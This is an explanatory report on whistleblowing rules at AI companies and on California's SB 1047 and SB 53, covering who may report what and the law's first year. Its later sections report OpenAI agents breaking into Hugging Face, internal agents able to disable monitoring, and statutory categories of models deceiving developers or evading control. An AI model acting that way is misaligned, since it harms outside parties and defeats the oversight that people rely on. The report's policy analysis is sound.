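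Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing rules in December 2025. This part covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing dangerous capabilities in its models, and separate, unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through an outside platform, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, but reports about him go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. LessWrong users had asked in 2024 for a way to reach a director other than the Amodeis, because an employee might want to report the chief executive.

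Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect by committing to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI described this as a first for a frontier AI company.

AIWI also credited Anthropic, too generously, with publishing without pressure from regulators or scandal. California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, AIWI had been running a campaign for publication since July with more than 35 signatories, and Anthropic had faced its own dispute over secret agreements in 2024. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

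### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind described the most generous rules of any company in the Future of Life Institute survey. It said it protected former employees, contractors, research partners and people who assist whistleblowers. It promised to acknowledge a report within 7 days, provide an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed those deadlines, the person who made the report could take the concern to regulators or other outside parties.

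That last promise resembles the letter's fourth principle, but it is hard to check. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and to "several internal policies", and in January 2026 AIWI still counted it among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. In reply to a question from the institute that mentioned accredited journalists as well as regulators, the company said it broadly protected external disclosure when internal channels failed. But it also acknowledged that some of its agreements limited public disclosure in ways that could deter staff from raising safety concerns. An employee would have to read the internal policies to learn which statement applied to a conversation with a reporter.

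xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported much weaker rules. Its unpublished policy covered only violations of law, named no technical measures to protect anonymous reporters, and did not prohibit any specific form of retaliation. A researcher there who wanted to report a lawful but dangerous release would have had no claim under the policy as xAI described it.

### What a published policy can prove

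Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare it with the company's answers. The institute asked about protection for staff who took concerns to outside parties, giving journalists and civil-society groups as examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered that they broadly protected such staff. In support, OpenAI quoted the part of its policy about government agencies, but the rest of the published policy offered no protection for talking to a journalist.

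Employees can also cite a published policy, but AIWI warns that internal policies generally do not create rights they can enforce, because US technology companies usually employ people "at will" and can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, staff who report only to their employer also lack the federal protection for people who report securities violations to the SEC.

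A company can also have a permissive policy and a restrictive contract at the same time. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI which would prevail if its employee handbook conflicted with an employment or severance agreement. The SEC's case against Guggenheim involved a similar conflict.

The best evidence of how the channels work in practice would be records of what happened to people who used them. In August 2024 Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who made one. A low number would prove little, but a series of reports that led to delayed launches or repeated tests would be much harder to fake. OpenAI did not commit to publishing such figures in its 2026 policy, and its dismissal of three researchers that October offers a different way to judge its practice.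 Anthropic has informally shared some information with METR about how staff used its own channel, according to AIWI, but has not committed to doing so regularly.

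## How whistleblower protections reached California's SB 53

From early 2024 until September 2025, California legislators worked on statutory whistleblower protections for AI developers' staff. Staff can enforce a statute in court, which they usually cannot do with a company's reporting policy. The legislators' drafts and committee analyses are public, so readers can check which protections were proposed after the letter and which were already under discussion.

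### Staff protections before the letter

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The bill included protections for staff by 20 March 2024, the date of the version analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). Under that version, a developer could not stop an employee from giving information to the state attorney general, or punish the employee for doing so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the information showed that the developer was breaking the bill's rules. Developers would also have had to tell staff working on the largest models about these rights.

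The bill already protected staff eight weeks before Vox's first article and eleven weeks before the letter, so neither can be the original reason for those protections. Three advocacy groups were already sponsoring the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

However, the March provision would have added little to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which already protected reports to the government about violations of state law. The researcher whose company skipped a safety test would have gained protection mainly because the bill required testing. The March text would not have helped her report a danger that broke none of the bill's rules.

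### What changed after June 2024

On 18 June, two weeks after the letter, SB 1047 came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's staff opened their analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), with three paragraphs from the letter, which they dated 2 June, two days too early, and attributed only to OpenAI staff. The quoted paragraphs describe the risks of AI and the weakness of corporate governance, and end before the signatories' complaints about confidentiality agreements. The committee used the letter mainly to argue that the state should regulate AI developers.

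The whistleblower provision was still essentially the same as in March. But Wiener promised the committee he would work on "expanding whistleblower protections" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, and the expansion followed that summer. A late version of *SB 1047* also let employees report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer hadn't broken the bill's other rules. It let them go to the state's Labor Commissioner as well as the attorney general, and it extended the ban on retaliation to a developer's contractors and subcontractors.

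The new wording addressed the signatories' complaint that whistleblower law did not cover dangers that were legal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. The March text already protected staff, so she must have been describing the expansion of those protections.

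Bauer-Kahan's explanation is the best evidence that the events of 2024 influenced the bill, because she is a legislator who helped write the change. Her quoted statement does not name OpenAI, but by August 2024 the company's exit agreement was by far the best-known example of what she described. Her explanation does not show how much of the influence came from the letter and how much from Vox's reporting, since both had publicised such agreements.

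The SEC complaint became public on 13 July, nearly four weeks after Wiener made his promise. It may have encouraged legislators as they settled the wording, but none is on record citing it as a reason.

Legislators accepted the signatories' account of the problem more readily than their proposed solution. The signatories wanted staff to be able to warn the public if other routes failed, but SB 1047 protected reports to state officials.

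### Insiders' support and the veto

Kokotajlo told The Markup that the whistleblower protections were among his reasons for supporting SB 1047. He also believed that if the bill had been law in 2022, it would have prevented Microsoft's alleged unapproved use of an OpenAI model in India or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because GPT-4, the model he thought was involved, would have been exempt from the bill's main duties. Bauer-Kahan's committee estimated that those duties would apply only to models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing model.

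In September 2024 about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). That is about nine times as many people as signed the letter. But the bill had many parts, so the number doesn't show how many of the employees cared about its whistleblower provisions.

The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google, which opposed the bill, said little about those provisions in their lengthy letters to lawmakers. The industry focused on the cost of the testing rules and the risk that liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can use and modify.

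Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller one might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The bill's whistleblower protections failed with it, but his objections were not about them, which left Wiener free to propose them again without the testing rules.

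### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models. The group's leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. They published their final report in June 2025.

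The group's main passage on whistleblowers appears in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The group cited a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, including US federal and European Union laws. According to the survey, many of these laws focus on illegal conduct. The group pointed out that a company could create a risk without breaking the law if it released a model without following its own safety policy. It suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, and mentioned the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity.

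According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the group also recommended that whistleblower protections cover contractors and third parties as well as employees, for "stronger accountability benefits".

The experts identified the same gap as the letter's signatories, but they supported their conclusion by comparing statutes. Their example of a company ignoring its own release policy resembles Kokotajlo's allegation about the test in India. It is also the obvious example for anyone thinking about voluntary safety policies, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they had him in mind.

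Their final report also can't be the reason SB 53 protected whistleblowers, because the protections were in the bill by March 2025, before the report came out. The protections came from SB 1047.

### SB 53 grows

In early 2025, SB 53 was a short bill that combined two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the text of 27 March, records no opposition. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

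Under the March text, employees could report that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They could also report false or misleading statements about how the developer managed such risks. The second category would have helped the researcher if her company had publicly claimed to run the test it skipped and the test concerned a danger on that scale.

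Developers also had to set up an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. The Right to Warn letter had also called for an anonymous route to the board. But the bill's sponsors defended the requirement by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the state would only be making an emerging norm compulsory.

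The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. They and their allies told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies commonly used broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which could stop staff from taking a safety concern to the government. Vox's reporting had made this complaint famous, but the sponsors presented it as an industry-wide problem. The committee argued more generally that whistleblowers were "the last line of defense" when companies put profit first, and that most government bodies lacked the expertise to assess AI models without inside information.

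The March text did not fully solve the problem the sponsors described. It prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a report, the phrase used in section 1102.5, but did not mention contracts. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, shows that Wiener had closed this gap by 8 July. The amended bill barred developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevented a protected report, including a report already protected by section 1102.5. Of the changes to the bill, this one most directly addresses agreements like OpenAI's.

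In July Wiener also greatly expanded SB 53, adding duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Staff could now report violations of those duties, and the protections covered contractors as well as outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. On 16 July the privacy committee approved the bill 9–0 over renewed objections from the technology industry, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee added independent audits from 2030 and an annual public summary of whistleblower reports with names removed.

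| Version | Who could report | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 20 March 2024 | Employees | Violations of the bill |
| SB 1047, late version, 2024 | Employees, including those of contractors and subcontractors | Violations of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | Employees | A critical risk, or false statements about managing one |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Employees, contractors and outside risk assessors | A catastrophic risk, or violations of the bill's transparency duties |
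| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the bill's transparency duties |

### Objections to the whistleblower sections

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. An Assembly floor analysis of the September text, *SB 53* (2025), reprints their letter. They argued that the bill rewrote "already robust" whistleblower protections for a single industry and that existing law covered AI safety.

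Their examples, a state law on unsafe working conditions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, do not support that claim, because neither covers a danger that a lawfully released model poses to the public. The groups themselves wrote that California's protections were "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal", and that limit was why the sponsors wanted a new law.

The trade groups had a better argument about clarity. A company can usually look up whether an act is illegal, but researchers often disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous. The groups thought phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" left too much room for interpretation. The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, had similarly objected to an earlier version, according to a floor analysis of the 2 September text, also titled *SB 53* (2025). It feared that whistleblowers' subjective readings of "catastrophic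 risk" could unfairly penalise responsible developers.

A blog post, *More on SB 53*, described the protections as "easily abused", although its author considered the bill as a whole less onerous than SB 1047. For instance, an employee facing dismissal for poor work might make a report, hoping to become harder to fire. The March text included a partial safeguard, which let a developer defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway. But this required "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, so a developer whose managers kept poor records could lose a case over a justified dismissal.

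### The September amendments

On 5 September the Assembly amended Wiener's bill to remove contractors from the whistleblower protections. San Francisco Public Press compared the texts of 2 and 5 September and found that the new version also limited protection to employees in safety roles. An engineer who discovered a danger outside her own job could lose protection she would have had under the July text.

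The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the audits. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish required documents, report incidents or follow their own safety plans. It doesn't cover retaliation, which employees challenge in separate lawsuits. The cut still affects whistleblowing indirectly, because a company has less to lose if an employee reveals that it broke the transparency rules.

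The privacy committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The changes were so substantial that the bill had to return to the committee on 11 September. Bauer-Kahan allowed each side two witnesses, who had two minutes each, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. It approved the bill 12–1 that day, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

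It is harder to establish who asked for the whistleblower changes. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson later declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and advocacy groups but no direct communications with Wiener's office. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

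Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He thought protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly, and he defended the compromise as a balance between public safety and trade secrets. As a sponsor, he had reason to present the compromise favourably but little reason to invent pressure from companies. His account is therefore good evidence that they influenced the narrowing of the protections, though he did not identify which company proposed which words.

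Anthropic publicly supported the amended bill, telling legislators in a letter that it would provide "clear whistleblower protections" and prevent competition from pushing developers to weaken their safety programmes. Some early supporters were less pleased. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network found the narrower definition of a whistleblower "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, had wanted protections that were "fairly broad and fairly standard".

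A year earlier, at the September 2024 US Senate hearing where Saunders testified, former Meta researcher David Evan Harris had warned that technology lobbyists in California could take well-intentioned language and make it "meaningless" at the last minute. The changes to SB 53 did come at the last minute, but "meaningless" is too harsh a description of the law, which still protects some reports about lawful dangers.

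### Older laws as models

Legislators based much of SB 53's whistleblower chapter on existing law. Wiener placed the chapter in the same part of the Labor Code as section 1102.5, as the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) shows. He reused that section's test of "reasonable cause to believe" and much of its list of people who may receive a report. Employees could also call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The sponsors said they were extending "essentially the same protections" to reports of serious risks that might be legal.

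San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and California's own health care law, already protected reports about safety practices that might be lawful. Wiener told the newspaper that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to do so. SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" also closely resembles the "substantial and specific danger" covered by the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989.

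California had also restricted secrecy agreements through its Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022 and lets workers discuss harassment and discrimination even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Former technology workers supported that law too, according to The Markup. A legislator who wanted to protect AI researchers in 2024 could therefore have drafted most of SB 53's whistleblower chapter from older laws without reading the letter.

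The events of 2024 better explain when legislators acted and why they paid attention to contracts. SB 1047 protected only reports of violations until that summer, after Vox's articles and the letter had appeared, and Bauer-Kahan cited secrecy agreements as her reason for going further. Wiener then carried the broader idea into SB 53. The sponsors again complained about such agreements in April 2025, and by July the bill prohibited contracts that blocked protected reports. No similar statement links that July change to OpenAI, so its connection to the exit agreement is likely but undocumented.

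San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention companies taking back vested equity. Legislators might have included a rule about this if OpenAI's exit agreement had been their main model for the problem. By 2025 OpenAI had said it would not take back vested equity, which may have made such a rule seem less urgent.

New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, with whistleblower protections for employees and contractors. San Francisco Public Press reported that after negotiations with the governor, the state chose to rely on its general whistleblower law instead. New York could do so because its general law, unlike California's section 1102.5, already covered dangers to the public that were legal. California's legislators would therefore have had a reason to write a special rule for AI staff even if OpenAI had never threatened anyone's equity.

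## What SB 53 protects and what it leaves out

The researcher whose company skipped a safety test has more protection under SB 53 than she had in 2024. Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must now publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If the plan commits the company to the test, skipping it breaks California law, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. If it doesn't mention the test, she has to rely on SB 53's new whistleblower chapter, which covers fewer people.

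That chapter consists of sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). It applies only to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Other developers have probably passed the threshold since then with newer, larger models.

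### Who can report what

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that it is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Reports of danger go beyond section 1102.5 because the danger does not have to involve breaking the law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, limits the term to incidents in which a model does one of three things:

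- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong. She can also report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models, because this chapter uses the term "foundation model," which can be any size. The transparency rules use the narrower term "frontier model."

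It is less clear who counts as a covered employee. The term means anyone employed to work on "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. They also include unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if this leads to injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, since they are responsible for addressing that last risk. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

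A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found it unclear whether "Attorney General" meant California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress was a "federal authority". The first question matters little, because SB 53 elsewhere gives California's Attorney General the job of reviewing these reports, and the federal one would count as a federal authority. The question about Congress is more serious, because an employee might reasonably think of reporting to her senator first.

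### What developers must do

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making either kind of report. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents her from making a report that section 1102.5 already protected. Because the law bans enforcement, a developer can no longer use confidentiality agreements that staff signed before 2026 to stop a protected report.

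Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can display a notice at every workplace and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or they can write to each covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgement. A company that sends the annual letter has to decide who is covered, so an employee who received one would have good evidence of her status if the company later disputed it.

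Large frontier developers must also provide the anonymous internal channel described in the March 2025 draft, with monthly updates for the person who made the report and quarterly reports to directors. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punishes her. The Institute for Law & AI, which identified this gap, adds that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to find out who made a report.

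### What happens in court

If a developer dismisses a covered employee after she makes a report, she first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

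Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a judge can grant a whistleblower a temporary order before a verdict if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on the whistleblower's colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order, though the developer may still discipline the whistleblower for unrelated conduct.

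If an employee wins her case, the court may make the developer pay her attorney's fees. SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't list what else she can recover. Luskin criticised legislators for not spelling out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which whistleblower laws typically mention. But the chapter's remedies add to those available under other California laws, and the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful employee to receive damages. Luskin also notes that California courts already let workers sue over dismissals that violate public policy. That older claim might help an employee whose report falls just outside SB 53.

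### Five cases

Suppose a safety evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus, and her managers plan to release it anyway. If she writes to the Attorney General, her employer can't punish her or enforce a confidentiality agreement against her for doing so. SB 53 protects her because assessing this kind of risk is her job, the law covers reports to the Attorney General, and an engineered virus could easily kill more than 50 people. Attaching the model's code would be riskier, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law, and releasing the model might be legal.

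A contracted tester who finds the same thing has no protection under the chapter, and the developer could end his contract the next day. If he works full-time for the developer on a long contract, he could argue in court that he is really an employee. If an outside evaluation firm employs him, the developer can stop hiring the firm. SB 53 does require the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so he could report there, but still without the chapter's protection.

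A marketing employee has a stronger position than the tester, although she knows far less about the danger. Her company releases a new frontier model without the transparency report that SB 53 requires at or before release. She is probably not a covered employee, but the missing report violates state law. Section 1102.5 protects her if she tells her manager, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services, and under section 1107.1 the new chapter does not limit this right. If the company had published its report on time and she merely thought the model was dangerous, neither section would protect her.

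The same employee could also report that her company had hidden a critical safety incident, made a materially misleading statement about its safety plan, or broken that plan. The Institute for Law & AI considers this one of SB 53's main advances. Before 2026, no California law dealt specifically with misleading statements about safety plans.

If the evaluator told a newspaper about the virus instead, SB 53 would not stop her employer from dismissing her, even if everything she said was true and the danger was imminent. Luskin describes the law as protecting employees "who warn the public", but journalists and the public are not among the permitted recipients. If she wrote to the Attorney General before speaking to the newspaper, the company could not punish her for the letter, but it could try to prove that it would have dismissed her for the interview alone.

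Now suppose the evaluator believes that a model could help someone release a poison that would kill 49 people, just short of the "more than 50" that the law requires. The Institute for Law & AI uses this example to show how arbitrary the threshold is. In practice, the exact number would seldom decide a case. The threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would exceed it. A poison that could kill 49 people in one building could also kill 60 in a fuller one, and the evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a material risk of that many casualties.

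The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes much more. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. Even if a chatbot contributed to hundreds of suicides, each would be a separate incident, and none would fit easily into the three categories. To be protected, an employee who reported that danger would need to suspect a violation of some other law. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out also falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

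### OpenAI's exit agreement under SB 53

SB 53 would probably have allowed most of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement. Section 1107.1 forbids contracts that prevent disclosures to a short list of recipients, and the General Release made an exception for government agencies. The non-disparagement clause mainly stopped people from criticising OpenAI in public, and SB 53 does not protect public criticism.

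A former employee could argue that a lifelong ban on criticism would discourage people from contacting an agency, even if the contract included exceptions. The SEC has accepted similar arguments under Rule 21F-17, which forbids any action to "impede" a report. SB 53 instead uses the word "prevents", and a contract can discourage a report without preventing it.

SB 53 also would not have prohibited OpenAI's threat to vested equity, because the company threatened people for declining to sign a contract, which is not a disclosure. If OpenAI had cancelled a covered employee's units because she wrote to the Attorney General, that should count as retaliation.

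Section 1107.2 should not change this. It excludes "loss of value of equity" from damage to or loss of property. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) interpreted this as limiting what a whistleblower could recover after a fall in the company's stock. But the law refers to damage to or loss of property only in its definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, so the exclusion more naturally means that a fall in share price cannot count towards the $1 billion threshold.

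Other parts of the General Release would have weakened a claim under SB 53. Staff gave up past claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, and the law's whistleblower chapter does not expressly forbid such a waiver. They also agreed to private arbitration, which Luskin says SB 53 permits.

It is unclear whether the chapter covers former staff. Someone fired for making a report was an employee when she made it, so she can presumably sue. A person who resigns and writes to the Attorney General six months later is in a weaker position, because the definition refers to "an employee responsible for" certain risks and she no longer has any responsibilities at the company.

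She could reply that a ban on restrictive contracts would achieve little if it stopped applying on the last day of work, which is when people sign exit agreements. Legislators also instructed courts to interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes. But they could easily have added "current or former", and a cautious lawyer would not tell a client in Kokotajlo's position to rely on them having meant to cover former employees.

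### Criticisms and the case for the design

SB 53 does not require whistleblowers to have proof or to predict harm accurately, so some criticism of the chapter goes too far. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects warnings before harm occurs only if they predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

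Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which usually lies in the future, or a violation of the transparency rules, even if it hurt no one. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, helps define who is a covered employee. The newspaper appears to have treated it as a list of what staff may report.

The complaint that too few people are covered is more persuasive. San Francisco Public Press estimated that the definition excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, outside partners and board members. The Institute for Law & AI sees one advantage in the limit, because people responsible for safety are best placed to judge a risk and will make better-informed reports. That is a good reason to take a safety researcher's opinion about a virus more seriously than a salesperson's,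 but it is a weak argument for excluding an engineer who watched a colleague switch off a safety monitor, since she is reporting something she saw.

The limit also leaves some employees unsure whether they are covered. An engineer who reports a problem in the mistaken belief that she is covered could lose her job without a remedy under section 1107.1. Encode's Sunny Gandhi defended the narrower definition as protection for trade secrets, but SB 53 already includes some safeguards for reports to the Attorney General. It exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another agency.

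Critics also object to the exclusion of risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin compared it with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. The exclusion could matter a great deal in military work. Two months before an amendment added it, the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a covered employee thought a lawful military use of a model could accidentally kill hundreds of people, she would have trouble bringing her warning under section 1107.1.

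There is a reasonable argument for not protecting disclosures to newspapers. A public report about a biological risk could help an attacker, and legislators gave public safety as a reason for keeping staff reports confidential. The Right to Warn letter also supported having staff try a confidential process first, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes public after the Attorney General ignores her.

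The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. So the evaluator who reported the virus might keep her job, but the company might still release the model.

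The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, a gap that is hard to defend. An employee's lawsuit is a greater threat to the company than the fine, particularly because the company has to meet a high standard of proof for its innocent explanation. But the employee has to be willing to sue, probably while looking for another job in a small industry.

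Supporters can argue that legislators never meant SB 53 to rely on staff reports alone. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the means to check what companies tell them. Officials can later use the evidence to write better laws. Staff of the California Legislature similarly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. On this view, an employee who reveals that a company broke its own safety plan is doing what legislators wanted.

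This design's weakness is that companies write the plans. If a developer promises to run a particular test before every release, any employee can report that it skipped it. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, the employee will struggle to identify a violation. Detailed plans give staff more protection, and a company that wants fewer reportable violations can write a vaguer plan. Ziosi lists the level of detail in these plans among the main choices California faces as it implements the law.

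### SB 53 in its first year

No lawsuit by an employee under section 1107.1 had become public by late 2026. Staff may have made reports to the Attorney General, but such reports are exempt from the public records law, so the lack of news is little evidence of how many people have used the chapter.

The transparency rules faced their first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. A developer generally has to report an incident only after serious harm, or when a model deceives the developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that choosing this narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

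SB 53's protection for an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in might have been broader than the company's duties under the law. Her protection would have depended on what the agents could do, not on the damage they eventually did. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, but she would still have needed reasonable cause to think that such an attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. That is plausible for agents that could have reached a bank or a hospital, but OpenAI would surely have disputed it.

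In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that companies usually prefer fewer rules. The requests Constantin describes would create new duties, and staff could report violations of them, but none would extend whistleblower protection to contractors or change the definition of a covered employee.

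On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

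Boone describes claims of public nuisance and deception, both based on older law, which suggests that the Attorney General may be able to act against a danger SB 53 does not forbid. If the court accepts that reckless AI development is a public nuisance, more staff could also claim protection under section 1102.5, because they would have reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law. Much of the evidence Boone mentions comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that internal agents could disable monitoring. Bonta also complained that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because the company lacked transparency, and insiders could help him establish it.

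### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would apply nationwide and cover more people and dangers than SB 53.

| Point | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees for reports of danger, and all employees for reports of violations | Current and former employees, and, according to Luskin, independent contractors |
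| Level of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number |
| Going to the press | No protection | No clear protection; the bill covers reports inside the company and to government |
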